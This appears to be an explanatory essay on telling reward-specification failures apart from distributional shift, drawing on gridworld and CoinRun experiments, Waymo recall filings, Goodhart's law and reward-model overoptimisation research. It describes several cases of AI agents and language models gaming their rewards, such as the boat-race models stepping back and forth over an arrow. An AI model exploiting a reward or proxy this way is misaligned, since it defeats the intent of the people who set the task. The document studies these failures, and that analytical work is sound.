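The right repair after a failure depends on its cause. If a car drives into a snowbank because its training data contained no snow, its engineers should collect images of snow. More images won't help if the car does so because its reward gives more for arriving on time than it deducts for hitting a snowbank. The two cars may behave identically, so a video of the crash often isn't enough to identify the cause, but three tests can help.

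| Test | Question | What engineers need | Result that points to the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit test | Would the failure remain with perfect learning and unlimited data? | The written objective and a way to find the behaviour that scores best | The best-scoring behaviour is still harmful |
| Score test | Does the objective rate the bad behaviour highly? | The written objective, a record of the behaviour and a realistic alternative | The bad behaviour scores at least as well as the alternative |
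| Intervention test | Does the failure disappear if engineers change only the data, or only the objective, and retrain? | The training software and data, and a failure they can reproduce | Only a new objective removes the failure |

The limit test follows from how Amodei and colleagues defined a wrong objective. The unlimited data has to include the conditions of deployment, because a network would learn little about night from even a billion daytime images. Since nobody can train forever, in practice engineers can add data and see whether failures become rarer. If the improvement stops, the cause may be a network too small to represent the right behaviour rather than a wrong objective.

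The score test needs no retraining. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded drive, changing it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and estimating the total reward for both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

For risky decisions, engineers should compare the expected scores of the options, not the score of the actual outcome. Suppose a reward deducts 1,000 points for a crash and gives 2 points for the time saved by overtaking. A car overtakes when the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000, and it crashes. The drive's terrible score doesn't show that the objective was right, because overtaking still had a positive expected score of 2 − 1 = 1 point under that reward.

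The intervention test gives the most direct evidence of a cause. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) used a language model that could answer as either of two characters, Alice or Bob, and two sets of tasks with the same underlying questions. Reinforcement learning on one set raised accuracy there and cut it to 0 percent on the other. Training on the other set instead moved the failure to the first. Only the data had changed, so it must explain where the failure appeared.

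Changing one thing at a time matters because the effects of a new objective can look like those of a new environment. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a grid in which an agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. In one version, the agent loses 0.0001 points for each move and 10 for a collision, and gains 10 for reaching the target. In another, the figures are 0.1, 1 and 1. A detour of 20 moves loses the agent 0.002 points in the first version and 2 in the second, which is twice the penalty for a collision. If the agent can carry on after a collision, it will learn from the second reward to go straight through obstacles rather than take that detour, and an observer might think it had failed to notice them.

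### A visible reward and a hidden one

These tests become exact when someone has written down what good behaviour is, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) does for a set of small grid environments. The agent learns from a visible reward, R, but the designers judge it by a hidden performance function, R∗. If R and R∗ are the same, the environment poses a robustness problem, such as distributional shift or safe exploration. If they differ, it poses a specification problem, meaning that the objective is wrong or incomplete.

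In their version of the boat race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per step. A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per step. Stepping back and forth over a single arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, which is also half a point per step. R∗ counts net progress around the track, so stepping back and forth earns nothing under R∗. The two behaviours tie on the score test, which is enough to show that R is wrong, because an agent that learned perfectly might do either.

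In the lava world, R and R∗ are the same. The agent must cross a bridge over lava to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. The test layouts move the bridge by one cell. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps on the original layout. In the test layouts, the Rainbow agents averaged −72.5 points and the A2C agents −78.5, while a good policy would score about 40. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. Both behaviors already scored very badly under the reward, so a wrong objective didn't cause the failure.

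That result is now mainly of historical interest. The networks were tiny, and the researchers deliberately trained them on only one layout. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of the same environments. With no training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged −34 in the lava world, and the best of four models averaged −7.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible reward. In the lava world, the models' scores rose steadily, and their validation scores also rose. In the boat race, the two larger models learned to step back and forth, which earned a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0. Further training therefore fixed the failure where R and R∗ agreed but not where they differed, as expected from the limit test.

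But a failure that persists after training doesn't prove that the objective is wrong, as another robustness problem shows. The agent has to cross an island to a goal without entering the water. Most of the trained models learned to head for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. Entering the water ended the attempt and lost fewer points than wandering until time ran out. Reaching the goal would have scored far more, but only the largest model learned to do so reliably, and only in one run.

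This also qualifies Leike and colleagues' argument that robustness problems are self-correcting. They reason that an agent collects more reward as it becomes more robust, whereas a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. The island models had an incentive to become more robust, but most never found the behaviour that would have earned more reward.

Çağatan and Zhao also told a model the goal of the boat race, which their instructions normally left out, and its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A stronger reasoning model scored 48 without being told the goal. Missing information about the goal therefore explains much of the first model's failure, but probably not all of it.

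Even in a grid, the diagnosis depends on how the designers define R∗. In another of the 2017 environments, an agent can drink whisky for 5 points, after which 90 percent of its actions are random. These random actions usually lose it more than 5 points, so the visible reward already favours leaving the whisky alone, and Leike and colleagues set R∗ equal to R. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the environment but subtracts the 5 points from R∗. An agent that drinks makes the same mistake in both versions, but R and R∗ differ only in the second.

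### How many crashes does a driving reward allow?

Nobody has a complete R∗ for driving, but people can agree on some comparisons. Almost everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that ends in a crash halfway. Knox and colleagues calculated the total reward for both outcomes under nine published reward functions, and seven gave the crash a higher total. More training can't correct that, because a car that learned such a reward perfectly would still choose a certain crash over staying parked.

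They then worked out how much risk each reward would allow. Let G be the total reward for an outcome and p the share of drives that succeed. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Take an invented reward that gives 10 points per kilometre, deducts 1,000 for a crash and gives a parked car 0. A successful 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, and a crash halfway earns 50 − 1,000 = −950. The equation gives

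p = 950 / 1,050 ≈ 90.5%,

which is 9.5 successful trips for every crash. Those trips cover 95 kilometres, and the failed one adds 5, so the reward favours driving as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 kilometres. In this example, the distance is just the crash penalty divided by the points per kilometre. Requiring a million kilometres between crashes would take a penalty of 10 million points.

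Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, obtained by multiplying the rate for their age group by 37, and one of the rewards was for a racing game. But even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten, a car that crashed far more often than a drunk teenager would still be acceptable under all nine.

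A huge penalty could teach an untrained policy never to move, which is a possible defence of these rewards. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start with a policy that already drives well, or start with a small penalty and gradually raise it to its proper value.

A bad reward function may still not be the cause of a particular crash. Even a lenient reward may score braking above hitting a wall, and a car that hits the wall anyway hasn't learned to earn the higher reward. To tell whether this has happened, a reader needs to know how much reward the trained policy earned. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight papers that rewarded following rules of thumb about driving, and only three reported this figure. The cause is clearer for the racing-game car. Its developers wrote that it didn't take the best line partly because it always tried to stay in the centre of the track, which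 their reward encouraged.

The way engineers choose rewards can make the two causes even harder to tell apart. Eight research teams described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Such a reward may work only in the setting where the engineers watched the car. On a different kind of road, the car may fail because the policy never learned about such roads, because the reward is wrong there and nobody checked it, or both.

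### Three Waymo filings

Waymo's recall filings describe failures in a few sentences, and a simple model shows why they are hard to diagnose. Let q be the software's estimate of the chance that the way ahead is dangerous, L the loss from driving into the danger, and S the cost of stopping. The car stops if

q × L > S.

Suppose L is 100 and S is 20. If the software estimates q at 0.1, the car drives on, because qL is 10, which is less than S. It would have stopped if q had been 0.3, or if its engineers had set S at 5. An observer would see the same behaviour whether the car misjudged the danger because the true chance was 0.3, or estimated the danger correctly but had the wrong priorities because S should have been 5.

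In its construction-zone filing with NHTSA, Waymo blamed wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the zone, or both. For the incidents in Phoenix, it said the cars did not recognise the signs closing the ramps. That suggests a perception failure, but not necessarily one caused by distributional shift. To establish shift, one would need to know how often similar closures appeared in the training data and whether the software could recognise the ones that did.

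To find out why the cars drove between cones in the Bay Area, engineers could replay the incidents in simulation and test each software change separately. Suppose the old software enters the closed lane in 40 of 100 replays. If better recognition alone cuts this to 12, and new priorities alone cut it only to 35, recognition was the larger problem. The June update changed several things at once, so even complete success on the road wouldn't have shown which change mattered. Waymo may have tested the changes separately, but the filing includes no such results.

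Keeping the cars off freeways is no help with the diagnosis, because it prevents these incidents whatever their cause.

In the flood case, the car slowed for the water, so the software didn't miss the hazard altogether. The filing with NHTSA limits the fault to faster roads, where stopping carries a greater risk of being hit from behind, which makes wrong priorities a plausible cause. But the software may also have underestimated the depth, or identified the water too late to stop, since a car braking at 3 metres per second squared from 40 miles per hour needs about 53 metres.

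To choose between these explanations, one would need to know how deep the car estimated the water to be, how far away it detected the water, and why it did not come to a full stop. Waymo's filing includes none of this. NHTSA told the company to describe its final remedy, and that description could provide a clue. A better depth estimate would suggest that the car had misjudged the water, while a new rule about when to stop would suggest that its priorities were wrong.

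The school bus filing with NHTSA describes something close to an accidental intervention test. The rule about making way for priority vehicles caused no such failure until Waymo changed the software's predictions. This suggests that the software's false prediction that the car was blocking another vehicle triggered the failure.

Yet Waymo's fix changed the priorities, and the limit test suggests that they were flawed too. Under the old priorities, a car that predicted everything perfectly and really was blocking the school bus in front of it might still have driven past the stop arm. The rules probably had a weakness that rarely mattered until the new predictions exposed it.

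School buses could have looked and behaved as they always had while the part of the software that chooses actions received predictions its engineers had not designed it to handle. In that sense, the update itself caused a distributional shift inside the car.

The evidence is incomplete because the August release and the remedy both contained other changes. Waymo's engineers also found the fault while investigating an increase in how often cars passed school buses, so some cars had presumably passed them before the release, for other reasons. Testing the old predictions with the new priorities, and the new predictions with the old priorities, would show how much each contributed.

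### When no single objective is written down

The score test assumes that someone can look up how the objective scores any behaviour. In behaviour cloning, the loss measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's recorded action. If a car trained this way drifts towards a ditch that the expert never approached, its actions there have no score because there are no recorded actions to compare them with.

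Engineers could ask what the expert would have done, as they do in DAgger, but then they are adding to the objective after the fact. The essay *Pop quiz* identifies this as the main difficulty in sorting failures by whether the objective was right. Nobody knows what feedback people would have given in situations that never came up in training, so engineers have to assume an answer, and the diagnosis can depend on which one they assume.

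How the reward function would score the agent's behaviour in a test can't have caused the failure. *Outer vs inner misalignment* argues that a policy's behaviour in a test depends on the rewards it received in training and on how it generalises from them. In the lava world, for example, doubling the penalty for falling into the lava on the test layouts alone would change the agent's scores but not its behaviour.

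Even when scores are available, the tests can give different answers. Suppose an expert drives for five hours, producing 450,000 images, and brakes for a pedestrian in 50 of them. Policy A copies every action except the braking, so it makes 50 errors. Policy B brakes correctly but differs from the expert in harmless ways on 1 percent of the images, so it makes 4,500 errors. If the loss counts every error equally, A scores 90 times better than B, so the objective is at fault under the score test. Under the limit test, the objective is not at fault, because a policy that copied the expert perfectly would brake.

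The intervention test doesn't settle this case either. Engineers could change the objective by multiplying the loss on the pedestrian images by 1,000, or change the data by including 1,000 copies of each of those images. Both changes give the same total loss. Policy A then has 50,000 weighted errors and B has 4,500, so training would favour B, and the choice between crediting the objective and crediting the data is arbitrary.

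*Pop quiz* also considers a test that avoids hypothetical scores by checking whether the feedback on the actual training data was good. If it was, the fault lies in how the system generalised. The test works for an expert who tailgates, because the recordings themselves contain the wrong behaviour. In the pedestrian example, every recorded action was right but the important ones were given too little weight, so the answer depends on what one means by good feedback.

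Shift and a wrong objective are also hard to tell apart when a system learns the reward itself from demonstrations. *GIFT* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose teacher keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the teacher meant that liquids should stay away from anything water could damage. If it then carried the coffee over a different electronic device, it would pass a score test based on the learned reward but fail one based on the teacher's intention. The reward is wrong because the demonstrations covered too few objects.

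A driving system with many parts may have no overall objective to check. One network might learn to label objects and another to predict where they will go, each with its own loss, while a planner weighs the costs of possible paths and engineers add rules by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the difficulties of reward design, such as resolving conflicts between aims, also apply to the objective functions inside such systems. When Waymo writes that its software gave something the wrong priority, that priority could have come from a learned cost, a number an engineer chose or a fixed rule.

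Each part of a self-driving car can pass its own tests while the whole car fails. A detector that finds 99 percent of traffic cones may score very well, and a planner that requires three cones to treat a lane as closed may work well in most tests. If a crew then closes a lane with two cones, the car can detect both and still drive in. One can't tell from either part's score whether three was the wrong number or two-cone closures were too rare in the tests for anyone to notice.

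The intervention test is still useful here because engineers can replace one part at a time. They can replay the incident with the correct positions of all the cones, then with perfect predictions, then with a different rule in the planner, and see which change keeps the car out of the lane. If two changes each prevent the failure, as may be true of the school buses, the failure has no single cause. Outsiders usually can't run these replays because the company holds the software and the recordings.

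## Does the division between the two kinds of failure hold up?

The main argument for the division is that the two kinds of failure need different repairs. Engineers can respond to a shift by collecting more data or restricting where the system operates, but if the objective is wrong, they have to correct the objective.

Amodei and colleagues discuss ways to fix a robot that knocks over a vase because its reward covers only the box it is moving. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room may contain too many fragile things to list. They could instead penalise any change to the room, but then the robot would also resist changes that people make. A better penalty would apply only to differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had been passive. "Passive" still has to be defined carefully, because suddenly doing nothing can be harmful when a robot is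 carrying a heavy box or a car is driving on a freeway.

These repairs change the objective, and training the robot in more rooms would not replace them. Conversely, a robot with a perfect penalty for breakage will still break a clear glass vase that its camera can't pick out. The division also helped researchers see where work was lacking. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues found a lot of research on shift and exploration, but much less on wrong objectives.

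Other research describes failures that are harder to place.

### A reward written for a map without lava

A designer writes an objective with certain situations in mind, so a reward that works well in one environment can be wrong in another. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. She expects only lawns and dirt paths, trains a vision system to recognise them, and bases the reward on its output. When the robot meets lava, the vision system's output is meaningless, which makes the reward arbitrary too, and the robot may drive straight in.

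The lava case is a distributional shift, because the training contained no lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues classify it as a wrong objective, because Alice's reward doesn't penalise lava. Both descriptions are accurate, and fixing only one fault might not save the robot. Even with a penalty for lava, the robot could still enter lava that its vision system labels as dirt, and recognising lava won't help if the reward doesn't penalise it.

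Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, not as a definition of it. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. Let r̃ be the reward she wrote, r∗ the one she really has in mind, and V the score, under r∗, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in training. Then

P(r̃ | r∗) ∝ e^(βV),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is higher for a designer who is better at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible r∗:

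P(r∗ | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r∗) × P(r∗).

If the training map has no lava, two candidates for r∗ that differ only in their value for lava give the same V, so Alice's written reward is no evidence about the value of lava. Suppose entering a lava cell could be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, each with a starting probability of one third. After the robot takes Alice's reward into account, each value still has a probability of one third.

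Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each step loses the robot 1 point. A direct route takes six steps and crosses one lava cell, so it could earn 4, 14 or 24 points. A ten-step detour earns 10 points for certain. The direct route has the higher average, 14 points, so a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava despite being uncertain about it. A robot that compares the worst cases, 4 and 10, takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined their method with this worst-case planning.

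They tested it on grid maps with no lava in training and 5 percent lava in the test. Their robot entered lava less often than one that optimized the written reward literally, even when it had raw sensor readings instead of a direct indicator of terrain. The task was much harder for both robots when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because a single lava cell mislabelled as a target can be enough to attract the robot. If a map has 20 lava cells and the classifier has a 10 percent chance of labelling each one as a target, there is an 88 percent chance that it mislabels at least one this way.

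A cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The planner needs a reference point for comparing rewards, and one option is to give the starting position a fixed value. The robot then tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure, which would be a poor default in traffic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be more useful, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed that idea.

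One can defend the division by stating which environments an objective is meant for. A reward that ignores trams is wrong only in cities that have them. If Alice's robot was always meant to work near lava, its reward was wrong from the start and the new map only exposed the fault. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the diagnosis depend on a list of environments that designers rarely have in full. It also means a company expanding to a new city has to recheck its objective as well as its training data.

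### The coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralisation, a system trained on a correct objective competently pursues an unintended goal in a new setting. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this in experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.

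In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how a success rate can hide this. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, since even an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

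This seems to fit neither kind of failure. The reward was right, and the agent kept its skills in the new setting. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, make the idea more precise with a definition that has two conditions:

- In the new setting, the system has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal. They count it as capable of a task if engineers could quickly tune it to do the task, compared with training a system from scratch.
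- Its behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal but does fit some other goal.

In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points, even though it could observe the losses. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first case is goal misgeneralisation, because in the second the agent no longer did anything competently.

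Both groups of researchers nevertheless regard goal misgeneralisation as a failure to cope with unfamiliar conditions, which puts it with distributional shift. One good reason for this is that the agent that ignores the coin scores badly under its own reward, whereas the circling boat scored very well. Another is that the usual repair for shift works. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often.

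The objection is still useful as a warning about severity. In the sphere game, following the wrong bot lost many points, while doing nothing or acting at random usually earned 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues argue that a system with intact skills and a wrong goal can use those skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations. But this comparison depends on how safe it is to do nothing, and a car that loses its skills at 60 miles per hour can kill someone without pursuing any goal.

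It can also be hard to tell which goal a system is pursuing. Running to the right and running to the wall look the same in an ordinary CoinRun level, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. In place of getting the coin, the part of the system that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

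### When the score causes the shift

A wrong objective can also produce a failure that looks like shift. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. The basketball example below comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the others come from the 2018 paper.

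| Effect | Why the measure stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score partly reflects error or irrelevant factors | A basketball team picks players by height alone |
| Extremal | Pursuing high scores leads to conditions where the old relationship fails | Wind gauges read too low in winds above their design limit |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal | A teacher alters students' grades |
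| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure for their own ends | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The extremal effect is the one that resembles distributional shift. Suppose the true quality of a drive is 6g − g² points, where g is the gap to the car ahead in seconds. The best gap is then 3 seconds. If the recorded drives contain only gaps of 1 to 2 seconds, engineers could fit the straight line 3g + 2, which is never wrong by more than a quarter of a point in that range. A policy trained to maximise the line will choose the longest gap it can. At 10 seconds, the line gives 32 points and the true value is −40. The policy left the range of the recorded drives because the line gives higher scores beyond it, not because of a change in the environment such as snow.

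*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models. Companies often train such models with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on most of them, and then optimised answers for the proxy's score.

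In the simplest method, called best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the computer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The distance d measures how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones:

d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1 when the model writes about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the largest number the researchers tried, it would be down to about 0.66.

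Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, then answers that score 4 points above average on the proxy will be 2 points above average on the gold score. Selecting harder still improves the gold score, but by less than it raises the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

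More generally, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how common very large errors in the measure are. If such errors are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and optimising the measure too much can make the true result worse, not just fail to improve it.

One way to keep the division is to apply it to each learned part separately. The proxy had the right objective, predicting the gold model's preferences, but failed under distributional shift. The policy trained on the proxy's score then had a wrong objective. In a system with several learned parts, shift in one can therefore give the next a wrong objective.

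The remedies still differ, as another of Gao and colleagues' formulas shows. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score follows R = d(α − β ln d). Suppose that engineers collect new judgments and retrain the proxy k times, with the policy moving a distance of d/k each time. If α and β stay the same, the total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining adds βd ln k points, which offsets part of the loss from moving outside the training data. It doesn't change the α term, which reflects the random error. The formula also leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want, which retraining on the gold model's labels wouldn't correct.

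### Mistakes that can be undone

A more practical objection is that the stakes may matter more than the source of a failure. In *low stakes alignment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers settings where a handful of decisions can't matter much, so people care only about average behaviour over a long time. Engineers can then keep retraining the system on the new conditions it encounters. It may make mistakes while it adapts, but they do little harm in total. The main remaining problem is to find a good objective.

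He makes this precise with three quantities. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost if the system behaves well afterwards, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, to about

ρk√T.

The average loss per decision is then about ρk/√T, which shrinks over time. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, it is 1 after 10,000 decisions, which is no better than losing the maximum every time, and 0.01 after 100 million. Standard theory guarantees this kind of result for simple learning problems with a perfect objective. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but doesn't prove it.

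A helicopter is clearly outside this setting. The one in the earlier example can make 1,000 flights worth 1 point each. A crash on an early flight loses nearly 1,000 points, so even if engineers retrain the policy after every flight, the limit is about 1,000 × √1,000, or 32,000 points. That is 32 times the most the helicopter could score, so the limit guarantees nothing. The small drone that researchers crashed 11,500 times had much lower stakes, because they could repair it. Training in simulation lowers the stakes in the same way.

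An agent that keeps learning can also destroy what it needs to learn from. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

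A fleet of cars falls between these cases. If a car stops awkwardly or takes a wrong turn, little harm is done and the company can fix the software. A death can't be undone, even if it barely changes the fleet's average. Delay also matters more for a fleet, because every car can repeat the mistake until the software is fixed. Suppose a new fault causes one serious injury every 10 million miles, the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and engineers take eight weeks to fix it. The fleet drives 32 million miles in that time, so the fault causes about three serious injuries.

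Restrictions like Waymo's limits on roads that might flood help here because they shorten the delay. Lower speeds instead reduce ρ by making each mistake less harmful.

Looking at the stakes doesn't replace the division, though, because low stakes make only one of the two problems easier. If a reward favours passing other cars too closely, retraining on every new drive will make the car better at it. Christiano also warns that a wrong objective can be dangerous even when every decision is minor, because things can get worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

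### Other ways to sort failures

In 2018, DeepMind researchers divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories. Specification and robustness roughly match the two kinds of failure in the 2016 classification. Assurance fails when people can't adequately monitor or control a system while it is working.

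Another common scheme separates outer alignment (finding a good objective) from inner alignment (making sure the trained system robustly pursues it). The next table applies each scheme to the same failures.

| Failure | 2016 classification | Specification, robustness, assurance | Outer and inner alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat circles to collect points | Wrong objective | Specification | Outer |
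| An agent runs past the coin | Trouble in learning | Robustness | Inner |
| A car misses pedestrians in the dark | Trouble in learning | Robustness | Inner, if the term covers lack of skill |
| Remote staff can't answer all the cars' requests | Not covered | Assurance | Not covered |

Assurance is a useful category for driverless cars. Their problems during the San Francisco blackout came partly from the arrangements for human help, and the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash wasn't watching the road. A better reward or more varied training images wouldn't have fixed these failures of human oversight.

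But the three-part scheme has the same trouble with new environments as the older one. In one of Arnold and Toner's fictional scenarios, software runs power plants for profit and ignores wear on the turbines. During an unprecedented heat wave it pushes the turbines too hard, and dozens fail. Arnold and Toner call this a specification failure, although unusual weather exposed it. In another scenario, driverless taxis brake whenever they detect a face near the windscreen, and begin stopping suddenly beside buses that carry a singer's portrait. Arnold and Toner call this a robustness failure because the pictures were unexpected. One could equally blame the rule of braking for faces, since a face was only a substitute for a person in danger.

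Christiano calls outer and inner alignment useful "intuitive handles" but doesn't think they divide the problem cleanly. If researchers working on outer alignment assume that a good objective will generalise correctly, they may overlook how a system gets from questions people can judge to questions they can't. His low-stakes setting avoids some of this vagueness because it defines the problem by how serious mistakes are and how long they take to correct.

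### From cleaning robots to very powerful systems

Amodei told Wiblin that the same kinds of things could go wrong with a video-game agent, a cleaning robot and an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human abilities). He tried to classify problems by what goes wrong, not by how powerful the system is. That was why he had been enthusiastic about a collection of online games, in which researchers could train an agent on one racing game, move it to another and watch how it misbehaved.

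Experiments on very different systems support him. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion adjustable numbers, ten examples of sums with two unknown quantities. In each example, the computer asked for the missing values before answering. When they gave Gopher a sum with nothing missing, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" Like the agent in CoinRun, it had learned a behavior that always worked in its examples.

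More recent systems make similar mistakes. In Fei and colleagues' 2025 tests, robot arms reached for alphabet soup instead of tomato sauce. They could probably have learned to pick up the sauce with little extra training, so the mistake looks like goal misgeneralisation.

Greater ability affected the two kinds of failure differently in Çağatan and Zhao's 2026 experiments with language models. In the island task, where the reward was right, only the largest model ever succeeded reliably. But the larger models were also the ones that exploited the wrong reward in the boat race. This suggests that more capable systems may cope better with new conditions but also exploit bad objectives more effectively. The evidence is limited because these were small models playing text games.

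Failures with similar causes can have different consequences. Amodei gave the example of an AGI put in charge of the economy before it knows how to run it, which does damage that takes a long time to undo. That is a high-stakes setting in Christiano's sense, even if the cause is as ordinary as that of a robot using the wrong cleaning fluid.

Very powerful systems may also fail in ways that simple robots can't. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their 2022 experiments to capture adversarial effects, because the models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that were.
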